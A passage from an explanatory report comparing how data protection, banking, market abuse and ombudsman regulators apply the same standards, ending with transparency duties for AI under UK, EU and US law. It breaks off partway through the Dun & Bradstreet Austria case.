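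Appeals added another difference. In October 2023 a British tribunal overturned the ICO's fine, so for a time Britain, like Austria, had a regulator's finding but no penalty. The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the UK GDPR does apply to Clearview. The appeal concerned whether British law reaches a foreign company that works for foreign law enforcement agencies, so we can infer little from it about how judges would interpret fairness or transparency.

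By April 2025, Clearview had paid none of the roughly €100 million in fines that EU authorities had imposed, according to Solomon. The differences between the fines have therefore not affected its finances so far. The Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the Greek decision, but no representative turned up to receive it. Italy's state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. No treaty allows the authorities to collect such fines in the United States, and Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. For people whose faces are in the database, the Dutch fine of €30.5 million has had much the same effect as Austria's decision not to fine the company.

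### The 101 complaints about Google and Facebook tools

In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the decision that had allowed companies to send personal data to the United States under an agreed framework. On 17 August noyb filed 101 complaints about European websites that still sent visitors' data there through Google Analytics, which measures how people use a site, or Facebook's business tools. The EDPB (2023) called the complaints identical, but the companies and the details of their contracts differed, so the complaints are slightly less comparable than the Clearview cases.

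The authorities set up a joint task force within three weeks of the complaints. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the supervisory authorities* (2023) records its results up to the end of March 2023, 31 months after the complaints were filed.

| Country or body | Position at the end of March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Hungary, Italy, Spain | The authority had issued at least one decision |
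| The other EU and EEA countries | No decision listed |
| EU institutions | Their own supervisor had decided a separate complaint about the European Parliament's use of Google Analytics |

The authorities in this table differ most clearly in speed. A website operator in France or Hungary could already have a decision to comply with while a competitor using the same tool elsewhere was still waiting for one. The table cannot show how many authorities disagreed about the law, because an unfinished case has no ruling on whether the law was breached.

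The task force did agree on several points of law. Its members concluded that a company could not rely on the old framework after the Court's judgment, or fix the problem by signing standard contract clauses with retroactive effect. They rejected encryption as a safeguard if the American provider held the keys and could be obliged to hand them over, and they rejected shortening visitors' IP addresses if this happened only after the data had reached the United States. They also agreed that a site operator who chooses a tool for its own purposes will normally be legally responsible for the data the tool collects.

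The authorities did not agree how far that responsibility goes, so each decides case by case. Whether an operator had also breached its duty to demonstrate compliance depended on the evidence it could produce. The agreed positions were only a "common denominator" and did not bind the EDPB, or the authorities in individual cases.

The task force also did not set a common penalty. The EDPB mentions orders to comply and, if necessary, to stop the transfers, but does not list each country's sanctions. Some operators received no order to stop because they had already removed the tools when their authority ruled. That difference was justified because the facts had changed. Readers need the national decisions to judge whether the remaining differences were justified. *Decisions re Google Analytics* records Schmalenberger's successful access request for such decisions.

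The authorities' agreement on the law is encouraging, but they reached it under favourable conditions. The Court had just ruled on the central question, and the authorities had a task force to apply the ruling. They have no comparable ruling on when a lending model treats women fairly.

### WhatsApp and the meaning of transparency

In the WhatsApp case, other authorities reviewed a single regulator's draft and recorded what they would have changed. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021) summarises the commission's inquiry. The inquiry began in December 2018 and examined whether WhatsApp had told people, including non-users, clearly enough what it did with their data. Complaints prompted the inquiry, but the commission handled them separately. A statistic such as noyb's could therefore count one fine alongside many cases that ended without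 one.

In December 2020 the Irish authority sent its counterparts a draft decision on WhatsApp. It had found serious breaches of the duties to inform people and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Mondaq's *Transparency matters*. Eight authorities from seven countries objected, including two from Germany. No compromise satisfied all of them, so the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). After the EDPB's decision in 2021, the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times its original proposal.

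The EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) addresses the objections one by one, so readers can separate arguments about transparency from arguments about money.

| Subject | Disputed question | Objectors | EDPB's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did WhatsApp explain clearly which interests justified its use of data? | Germany, Italy, Poland | No, so Ireland must add a breach |
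| Transparency | Did it fail to give users another item of information that the GDPR requires? | Germany | Yes, a breach and not just a recommendation |
| Transparency | Did it also breach the general principle of transparency? | Italy | Yes, given how serious the failures were |
| Personal data | Were non-users' converted phone numbers still personal data? | France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Portugal | Yes, which widened an existing breach |
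| Fining | Whose turnover counts, and does it affect the amount? | Germany | The whole group's, and yes |
| Fining | Should every breach count towards the fine? | France, Germany, Portugal | Yes |
| Fining | Did WhatsApp break the law intentionally? | Hungary, Italy | Not shown |
| Fining | Was the proposed fine high enough? | Germany, Hungary, Italy | No |

On the first question in the table, the authorities disagreed directly about what transparency requires. The GDPR lets a company use some data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", which it must explain. WhatsApp's notice gave reasons such as providing "measurement, analytics, and other business services". The Irish authority thought this was clear, since the notice listed the relevant interests in bullet points under each purpose. The German federal authority objected that readers could not tell who WhatsApp's "other partners"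 were. The Polish authority wanted the notice to name specific interests, and the Italian authority thought WhatsApp had confused the purposes with the interests.

Both sides were applying the same sentence of the GDPR to the same web page, and the EDPB agreed with the objectors. In its view, people need to know which interest applies to which use of their data, and whose interest it is, before they can decide whether to object.

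Officials within the Irish authority also disagreed on this point. Its investigator found a breach, but the official who took the decision overruled her. A different decision-maker might have agreed with her, leaving the Polish and Italian authorities less to object to. A dispute between authorities therefore may not reflect a clash of national interpretations.

Regulators can disagree about whether breaching a specific duty also breaches the general principle behind it. In its draft decision on WhatsApp, the Irish authority found that the company had breached the detailed duties to inform people, but it made no finding on the broad principle that processing must be transparent. The Italian authority argued that failures of this kind also breached the principle. The EDPB agreed in WhatsApp's case because the failures were so serious and widespread, but said that a breach of the detailed duties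 does not always breach the principle. Each authority must therefore still judge how serious the failures are in later cases.

Six authorities, more than joined any other objection in the table, disputed the Irish draft's more technical conclusion that WhatsApp had made non-users' phone numbers anonymous. When users let WhatsApp read their address books, the app also collected the numbers of people who had never joined. It converted each number into a shortened code and deleted the original. WhatsApp argued that nobody could identify the person behind a code because each code could stand for at least 16 numbers.

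The EDPB disagreed, partly because WhatsApp stored each code with the numbers of users who had a matching contact. WhatsApp could also rule out numbers that belonged to existing users, which might leave only one possible number for a code. The authorities were arguing about whether the codes were personal data, and therefore whether WhatsApp had to tell non-users about them at all, rather than how clearly a company must explain itself. AI regulators will face similar disputes whenever a duty of transparency depends on a technical fact about a system.

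The authorities also disagreed about how to set the fine. The Irish authority had found three breaches but proposed a fine only for the gravest, because it read the GDPR as limiting the total to the fine for that breach. The French authority objected that a company with several breaches would then pay much the same as a company with one. The Irish authority replied that there was no agreed interpretation and that other authorities' practice varied significantly. It also considered turnover relevant only to the legal maximum, not to the amount set below it. The German federal authority thought a fine should be large enough for a company of Facebook's size to notice, and calculated that the proposed fine came to at most €0.11 per person affected.

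After working out a range for WhatsApp's fine, the Irish authority checked it for consistency against an earlier French fine on Google. The Hungarian authority objected that WhatsApp's failures affected more people, and the Irish authority replied that the French case involved more extensive use of data. The regulators could not agree which case was worse, so the precedent gave them little guidance.

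The EDPB sided with the objectors on turnover and on counting every breach, and ordered a higher fine without setting its amount. But it agreed with the Irish authority that the evidence showed negligence rather than intent. It also dismissed several objections without considering their merits, including two German complaints that the inquiry was too narrow, because they did not meet the formal requirements. Those disagreements remained unresolved. Other authorities may have disagreed with the draft without objecting, since writing an objection that meets the requirements takes time and staff.

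Even so, the authorities agreed on a great deal. The Journal (2021) reported that other authorities had not contested the overwhelming majority of the Irish findings. The EDPB also accepted the Irish assessment that the breaches were very serious and affected an extremely large number of people, but it thought a fine of €30 million to €50 million was far too low for such breaches.

The four additional findings contributed to the increase in the fine, though the EDPB did not say how much each correction added. It also ordered the Irish authority to change its method by considering the whole group's turnover and counting the breaches that the draft had already found. Two authorities that agreed completely about transparency could therefore still have proposed very different fines. The EDPB has since issued guidelines on calculating fines, and WhatsApp's challenge to the decision reached the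 Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2026.

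## How financial supervisors apply the same standards

American bank supervision offers much better evidence than a single case such as Clearview, which cannot show whether some authorities are consistently stricter than others. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining the same banks, on a fixed timetable and with the same grading scale.

### Federal and state supervisors of the same banks

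An American bank can get its charter, or licence, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency. If the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, that agency is the Federal Reserve. Otherwise it is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits. Congress passed a law in 1994 to spare banks two examinations in the same year, and the two supervisors now take turns examining each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

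Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank an overall grade on the same scale. A 1 or 2 means few concerns, while a 3 or worse brings much closer supervision. The rating also affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. Some components depend largely on figures in the accounts, but the management grade depends on the examiner's opinion of the people running the bank, so grading management is much more like applying a principle.

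*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares each bank's federal ratings with its own state ratings between 1996 and 2010. A simple comparison of all federal and state ratings would be misleading, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank might look for a lenient supervisor. The paper avoids this problem by using the rotation, since the timetable determines who examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition. The cases are not quite matched, because a year or more separates the visits, but there is no reason why banks should regularly get worse just before a federal examination and recover before a state one.

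| Type of rating change | By federal supervisors | By state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Downgrades where the Federal Reserve and a state alternate | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades where the FDIC and a state alternate | 60% | 40% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues write that federal supervisors downgrade banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The ratio is about 1.6 to 1 in the pooled figures and 2.7 to 1 for the Federal Reserve alone. This is a level difference, because it runs in the same direction across 15 years of examinations. It appears in all six rating components and is largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

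However, most examinations left the rating unchanged. At a bank's first federal examination, a downgrade was about seven percentage points more likely than an upgrade. At the state examination that followed, upgrades were more likely by about five points. The average rating therefore moved in a saw-tooth pattern, as state supervisors reversed part of what federal ones had done. The rotation covers only banks whose last overall rating was 1 or 2, so these figures are weak evidence of how the two sides treat banks already in trouble.

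The true gap between the supervisors' ratings may be wider than the measured one. Banks began to adjust their expenses, profits and reported bad loans in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If they did this to look better to the stricter supervisor, their federal ratings would have been lower still without the adjustments.

### What the leniency cost and where it came from

In the periods after examinations by the stricter federal supervisors, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns, though they did not lend less. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as federal supervisors making banks admit to problems and deal with them.

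The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. States with a bank failure rate one standard deviation higher had a gap about 40% larger. In states with more lenient examiners, banks also repaid less of the government money they had received in the financial crisis, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. Individual banks were also more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had rated them more harshly than state examiners had.

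This evidence does not prove that lenient supervision caused the failures, since nobody assigned lenient supervisors to states at random. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the best number of troubled banks is probably above zero because an economy needs some risk-taking. They also compared banks before and after the rotation began. Once the supervisors alternated, banks that had faced both together received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Halving the number of federal examinations seems to have made supervision more lenient overall.

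The state supervisors' upgrades and the timing of their leniency both count against defending the arrangement as a low-cost division of labour, in which the state makes a quick check and the federal agency a thorough one. A quick check should not undo the findings of a thorough one, and state supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need watching.

That timing is also the best clue to the cause. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% larger when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% larger when house price growth fell by a comparable amount. State supervisors apparently worry about local jobs and credit, while federal supervisors care more about the banking system as a whole. This is a local incentive, one of the causes listed earlier, and rewriting the rating manual would not remove it.

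States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or employed more examiners with over five years' experience, also gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made no clear difference.

The evidence that corruption explains this leniency is weak. Agarwal and colleagues found no link between leniency and several measures of state corruption. Examiners in lenient states also left for jobs in finance less often, not more often, as they might if they were going easy on future employers. The researchers took this as a sign that these examiners were less able. But state supervisors were also about 30% more lenient towards banks one standard deviation larger. Large banks pay higher fees to state supervisors (federal agencies charge them nothing for examinations), employ more local people and are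 harder to understand, so this result fits nearly every explanation.

### The supervisors' objections

State supervisors disliked the research from the start. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), an article reposted on Sumit Agarwal's website, reports the response of California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf. He objected that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve System, one of the parties being compared. He also said that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations, and he feared that politicians who wanted a single federal supervisor would use the results.

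Haraf's point about timing would explain scatter in the ratings, but not why federal supervisors were consistently stricter. Amit Seru, one of the two university researchers, made the same reply. The objection about independence is harder to dismiss. CAMELS ratings are confidential, and Seru said the analysis took place inside the Federal Reserve, which then passed the statistical results to the academics. Outsiders cannot repeat the work without the Federal Reserve's permission.

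Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, objected that the supervisors talk to each other continually and that the alternation mostly decides who signs the report and discusses it with the bank. If so, the supervisors still graded the same banks differently after sharing what they knew. Seru conceded that even examiners within one agency will see things differently, and asked how much inconsistency a supervisory system can tolerate.

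### Differences between individual examiners

Two of the same researchers later helped measure that inconsistency in *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. The paper predicts each bank's overall rating from its accounts, its state and the date. The difference between the actual and predicted rating reflects whatever else the examiner saw or believed. A single rating harsher than predicted doesn't show that the examiner is harsh, because the examiner may have found a real problem that the accounts did not show. But supervisors rotate examiners among the banks in a state, which works much like random assignment, so an examiner whose ratings are repeatedly harsher than predicted is probably a harsh one.

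Examiners differed considerably in how severely they rated banks. After a correction for the small number of examinations per examiner, the standard deviation of their severity was 0.135 rating points. That is more than a quarter of the standard deviation of a single bank's ratings over time, which was 0.48 points.

In simulations, a healthy bank that should have received a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of receiving a 3 or worse, and a 5.0% chance of receiving a 1, because of who examined it. If ratings are independent across examinations, a bank that deserves a 2 every time has a 35% chance of at least one unsatisfactory rating in ten examinations (1 − 0.958¹⁰). On the measure of disagreement used earlier, two examiners drawn at random would disagree about whether such a bank is satisfactory about 8% of the time (2 × 0.042 × 0.958).

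The 4.2% also looks large compared with how often ratings change. Only 6.7% of banks rated 2 moved to a 3 at their next examination, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest that most such changes could come from a change of examiner. Their suggestion rests on a simulation, which can't establish whether a change of examiner caused any particular downgrade.

Banks respond to a harsh rating whether or not they deserve it. A rating that was one point worse purely because of the examiner raised a bank's main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points within a year, about a quarter of the typical level, and cut loan growth by nearly ten points. Banks in states with less predictable examiners also held more capital and lent more cautiously beforehand, apparently to protect themselves in case they were assigned a harsh one. A bank that receives an undeserved 1 may meanwhile get less supervision than it needs,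 which does not offset the effect of an undeserved 3 on another bank.

Comparing these results with the earlier study shows that most of the inconsistency lies within each agency. In the later data, federal examiners were on average 0.07 points harsher than state examiners. Before the correction for small numbers, the standard deviation between examiners was 0.16 points among federal examiners, among state examiners and in the two groups combined. If the two groups were the same size, a 0.07-point gap would account for only about 5% of the variance between examiners, so closing it would leave most of the individual differences in place.

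Each examiner's severity is stable, so a colleague comparing two examiners' files would call the gap between them a level difference. A bank does not choose its examiner, so it cannot distinguish that difference from noise. Rotating examiners is fair in that every bank faces the same odds, but it does not make individual ratings more accurate.

### How examiners who agree on the parts disagree on the whole

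Examiners must consider the six component grades when they set the overall rating, but no formula sets the weight of each. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that, in practice, examiners gave management 49% of the weight, asset quality 15%, capital 12% and earnings 11%, with the other two components sharing the rest.

This produces disagreement in two ways. Management is among the components hardest to predict from the accounts, so examiners have the most room to differ on the component that counts most. Examiners who agree on all six grades may still combine them differently.

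Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners gave it a 3 for management and a 2 for each of the other five components. An examiner could combine these ratings by calculating a weighted average and rounding it to the nearest whole number.

| Weight on management | Weighted average | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.40 | 2, satisfactory |
| 49% | 2.49 | 2, satisfactory |
| 55% | 2.55 | 3, unsatisfactory |

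The bank actually received a 3. Real examiners do not round averages like this, but the table shows how a modest difference in emphasis can move a bank across the most important rating threshold. In practice, the quarter of ratings that were harshest relative to what the accounts predicted gave management 37% more weight and earnings 22% less than the most lenient quarter did.

Regulators who judge the rejected loan applicant's case could diverge in the same way. Two of them might agree on the facts, and even on the grade for each factor: the bank's notice was clear, its data were accurate and its model refused women somewhat more often than men. They could still reach opposite conclusions about whether the bank had treated her fairly, because one gives more weight to the notice and the other to the refusals.

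### Examiners against a simple formula

A formula could replace inconsistent examiners and would give identical banks identical ratings. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that simple formulas often forecast better than experts. Agarwal and colleagues tested a formula that predicted the rating an average examiner would give, using only the bank's accounts, its state and the date.

The examiners' actual ratings better predicted which banks would have an unsatisfactory rating a year later and which banks' loans were about to go bad. For the second test, the researchers looked only at loans made before the examination, and only at the following quarter. A bad rating makes a bank lend more carefully, so without these restrictions an examiner who correctly predicted trouble might have looked wrong because the rating helped prevent it.

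The formula did worse than examiners because it lacked the information they get from reading the bank's internal documents, going through its loans and questioning its managers. When an examiner rated a bank worse than its accounts suggested, the bank's existing loans tended to deteriorate. Some of what looks like personal discretion is therefore knowledge about the bank, which a supervisor would lose by abolishing that discretion.

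But the examiners who used the most discretion, departing furthest from the predicted ratings, forecast no better than those who stayed closer to them. The researchers then tried a compromise that kept each examiner's six component grades but combined them with fixed weights, which reduced management's share to 29%. This version predicted problem loans slightly better than the actual ratings did. It was worse at predicting the bank's next rating, although the next examiner had probably seen the previous rating and may have leaned towards it.

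The gain from fixed weights was small, and the result depends on treating loan performance as what a rating should predict. Still, the study is one of the few to test a partial restriction on judgement, and it suggests that examiners are more useful for grading a bank's management than for deciding how much that grade should count. The researchers left out advanced machine-learning models because AI was improving so quickly that the comparison would soon have been out of date.

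### Market abuse sanctions in Europe

Bank ratings are unusual because they give researchers a common scale and a rotation of supervisors. For supervisors of financial conduct, who police how firms and traders behave, researchers mostly have counts of sanctions. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans insider dealing and market manipulation in every member state, and each national authority enforces it at home. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which co-ordinates these authorities, they issued 377 sanctions under the regulation in 2024. Italy issued 80 of them, or 21%. Portugal issued 26, none of which was a fine.

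Italy's large share means little because sanction counts, like GDPR fine totals, depend on which cases an authority receives and how it counts them. Portugal's record is more informative because it concerns the choice of remedy: none of its 26 sanctions was a fine. If each sanction had even a 20% chance of being a fine, the chance of seeing none in 26 would be about 0.3% (0.8²⁶). Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and Portugal probably had milder cases, different national procedures or a preference for other remedies. The totals cannot show which, because the Italian and Portuguese authorities did not judge the same case.

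### "Fair and reasonable" in Britain

In Britain, two bodies that are meant to do different jobs can judge the same financial firm's conduct. The FCA writes rules for firms and supervises them. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles individual customers' complaints, as a quicker and simpler alternative to the courts. By law, it decides each complaint by what the ombudsman considers "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The FCA's rules are relevant but not decisive, so a firm can lose a complaint even if it complied with them.

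The UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) describes complaints that this test leaves too much to the ombudsman's discretion and ties decisions too loosely to the FCA's standards. Firms also told the FCA that they treat individual ombudsman decisions as binding expectations, although these decisions don't go through the consultation that the FCA must hold on a rule. The minister introducing the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords in June 2026 said that the ombudsman acts as a "quasi-regulator" in "a small but significant minority of cases", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Financial Services and Markets Bill*.

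That phrase is hard to turn into a rate. The ombudsman resolved more than 225,000 complaints in 2024/25, so even 1% would be over 2,000 decisions a year.

The clearest example comes from the Centre for Responsible Credit, a campaign group that opposes the reform. Its paper *The financial services bill: don't let irresponsible lenders off the hook* reviews 250 ombudsman decisions about credit cards for people with poor credit records. The ombudsman upheld about a third of the complaints, many of them against lenders that had followed the required process. One decision, from December 2025, concerned a man whom Capital One had given a card with a £500 limit, which it later raised to £1,250. The ombudsman accepted that the lender's initial checks were "reasonable and proportionate", the FCA's test. But those checks had shown that he already owed more than £24,000, and the ombudsman found that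 lending him more was irresponsible.

This decision may not conflict with the FCA's rules, although firms can cite it as proof that compliance does not protect them and the campaigners cite it as proof that compliance leaves customers unprotected. As the Centre for Responsible Credit notes, the rules also refer to whether repayments are sustainable and whether the credit would have "a significant adverse impact" on the borrower, and they define neither term precisely. The lender may have met the rule about checks but breached the rule about affordability. In that case the dispute is over what an open-ended rule means, and telling the ombudsman to follow the rules will not resolve it.

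Under the government's plans, the ombudsman will have to find that a firm acted fairly and reasonably on any part of a complaint where it met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules. Where no FCA rule applies, the existing test will remain. If the ombudsman thinks a rule is ambiguous, it will have to ask the FCA, which will have 30 days to reply, though in complicated cases the FCA may at first reply only that it is looking into the matter. Customers and firms will be able to request a referral, but the ombudsman will decide whether to make it. The Chief Ombudsman will take overall responsibility for decisions, to make them more consistent with each other and with the FCA.

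Neither side will be able to appeal against a decision. Several firms wanted a right of appeal, but the UK government thought appeals would defeat the purpose of a quick and cheap service. The government also dropped the idea of making the ombudsman a subsidiary of the FCA, which most respondents on both sides opposed because it would have threatened the ombudsman's independence.

Consumer groups replied that the broad test exists so that an ombudsman can deal with circumstances the rule-writers did not foresee. Some feared that referrals would delay complaints and mostly help firms, which know the rulebook better than their customers. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate*, Lord Sikka objected that the ombudsman would have to find for firms that had "ticked the right boxes". The Centre for Responsible Credit says that ombudsmen could uphold complaints only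 if they found a rule breach. The government describes a narrower change, which keeps the old test for matters that the rules do not cover. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet August 2026* (2026) likewise describes closer alignment with the FCA's rules "where those are relevant".

The plan works best for specific rules, but the FCA's handbook also contains broad principles, including the Consumer Duty, under which firms are expected to achieve good outcomes for retail customers. The ombudsman must make much the same judgement as before to decide whether a firm complied with a duty like that. The government recognises this difficulty and intends to take a power to exclude particular rules from the new test or treat them differently. It has not yet decided how it will treat the Consumer Duty under the test.

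Today, an ombudsman could accept that the bank had followed every specific FCA rule and still decide that it was unfair to reject the loan applicant using a model that misread self-employed people's incomes. Under the reform, the decision would depend on whether a specific rule covered the bank's use of the model. If only the Consumer Duty applied, the ombudsman might have to ask the FCA what the duty required, and the FCA's answer would guide later cases as well as this one. Outcomes would be more predictable, but the ombudsman would lose some freedom to respond to the applicant's circumstances.

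The two bodies also disagree partly by design, because Parliament gave the ombudsman its own test. Some of the difference between the ombudsman's decisions and the FCA's rules is therefore justified variation in the sense used earlier. The reform would narrow that difference by changing the law. It would do less for a customer whose complaint would succeed with one ombudsman and fail with another, except through the Chief Ombudsman's new responsibility and regular reports on how the service treats common types of complaint.

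None of the Bill's changes is in force. According to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), the Bill had passed the Lords and was before the Commons in late November, either in committee stage or about to enter it. The ombudsman has meanwhile made one smaller change itself. Since 1 October its rules have stated explicitly that it judges firms by the standards of the time, so it judges a complaint about a 2015 loan by 2015 standards. It had also proposed to stop considering "good industry practice", which can demand more of a firm than the FCA's rules do. Firms generally supported the proposal and consumer groups opposed it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) keeps good industry practice in the test while Parliament considers the Bill.

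## What regulators mean by transparency in AI

Two bank examiners who disagree about a rating are at least grading the same thing. Regulators that ask for transparency in AI often want different documents for different readers. The word covers four duties:

- disclosure, which means telling people that AI is in use
- general explanation, which means describing how a system works to anyone it may affect
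- individual reasons, which means telling one person why the system reached its decision about them
- technical documentation, which means giving regulators or business customers the details they need to check a system

A bank can meet any one of these duties and neglect the rest. It can label its chatbot without explaining why it refused a loan, or keep a long file of test results that is little use to the applicant it turned down.

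British regulators have tried to define transparency together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its members are the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022) lists four groups who need information about an algorithm: the people it affects, the staff who operate it, the companies that buy it and the regulators that monitor it. The DRCF also warns that people may game a model if they know too much about it, so each group should get a different amount of detail.

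The DRCF's *AI Transparency* (2024), which summarises a workshop, defines transparency more narrowly, as telling users and other affected people whether and how a service uses AI. This definition leaves out operators, buyers and regulators. But the article also describes Ofcom's powers to demand information for itself, and the CMA's view that developers of AI models should inform the businesses that use them. The four regulators therefore agreed on a definition that does not cover everything they ask for.

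### What each British regulator asks for

The medicines regulator, the MHRA, is not a member of the DRCF. It set out its approach with its American and Canadian counterparts in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), which is non-binding guidance.

| Regulator | Legal basis | Audience | Content required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | UK GDPR | People whose data a system uses | That automated decisions take place, how they work, and the reasons for each significant one |
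| FCA | Financial services law, including the Consumer Duty | Retail customers | What they need to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions |
| CMA | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Consumers | Whatever they need for an informed choice, which may include the fact that they are dealing with AI |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | The public and Ofcom | Whatever Ofcom specifies in a notice, which may include how algorithms work |
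| MHRA | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, with non-binding guidance | Clinicians, patients and others who rely on a device | Intended use, performance, known limits and, when available, the device's logic |

The ICO's requirements are the most detailed. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) says an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, when they ask for it, and when it makes an automated decision about them. The first two duties call mainly for a general explanation, and the third for individual reasons. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says an organisation cannot meet the third duty by repeating its privacy notice. A loan applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

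This duty to give reasons applies only if the decision has a significant effect and no human was meaningfully involved. If a loan officer properly considers the model's score before refusing the applicant, the duty does not apply, but the ICO's general transparency requirements still do.

The underlying law has been in force since 5 February 2026, but the ICO's interpretation is still a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform the statutory code on AI. The ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming in mid-November.

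The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses to disclose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, if knowing about it might affect customers' decisions. A business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Gray and Lethaby (2026), two lawyers who compare this guidance with the ICO's, drop the condition and write that firms must tell customers whenever they use an agent. Firms that follow the lawyers' version will disclose more than the CMA asked for, and a conditional principle may become an unconditional rule without any regulator deciding that it should.

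The FCA relies on general duties, and nothing in its part of the DRCF article requires a bank to tell applicants that a model scored their application. Under the Consumer Duty, a bank must act in good faith and give customers the information they need. A customer deciding whether to apply elsewhere might need to know why the bank refused them more than they need to know that AI was involved. Ofcom's powers cover certain online services, so they do not cover the bank's lending model.

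AI agents make it harder to tell who must provide the explanation. If a comparison site's agent recommends a loan, the CMA expects the site to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with lenders. Several companies' systems may contribute to that recommendation. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO has asked for evidence on which company is legally responsible for an agent's use of personal data, among other subjects. The advertising report says firms need evidence from their suppliers about data sources and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. Lenders need such evidence too, because a bank that buys a model without adequate documentation may be unable to give applicants reasons for its decisions.

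### The EU's AI Act and American refusal notices

The EU's AI Act has brought in disclosure duties before most of its documentation duties. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is AI, unless that is obvious. Companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 without changing the substance of these transparency duties.

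The amendment did delay one of them for older products. AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output so that software can recognise it. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this requirement has applied since August to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market. A mark that software can read may be invisible to a person, so it does not replace a visible label where the Act requires one. In *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, Friedman (2026) warns designers that the sparkle icons many apps use for AI features are not enough.

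Credit scoring is on the postponed high-risk list, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. Once the high-risk duties apply, suppliers of scoring models will have to keep technical documentation and give banks instructions for use. Banks will have to tell applicants that a high-risk system helps decide on their loans. Until then, the AI Act requires that customers be told when they are talking to a bank's chatbot but not when a model is used to refuse them a loan, although the GDPR covers much of that gap.

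For decades, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. However, the official commentary on the rule allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the problem was that she had moved recently.

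American law therefore requires reasons for individual decisions, but not a general explanation or disclosure that AI was used. It also applies more widely than the ICO's duty to give reasons, because it still covers applicants when a loan officer makes the final decision.

### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR entitles people who face certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

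A mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that it had a trade secret to protect and had told her enough. It had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but in 2019 a federal court held that this did not let her understand her score.

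CK then asked Vienna's city council to enforce the judgment. The council refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing further. She went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these details. The original explanation lacked detail and also appeared to be wrong, since it showed her as having very good credit.

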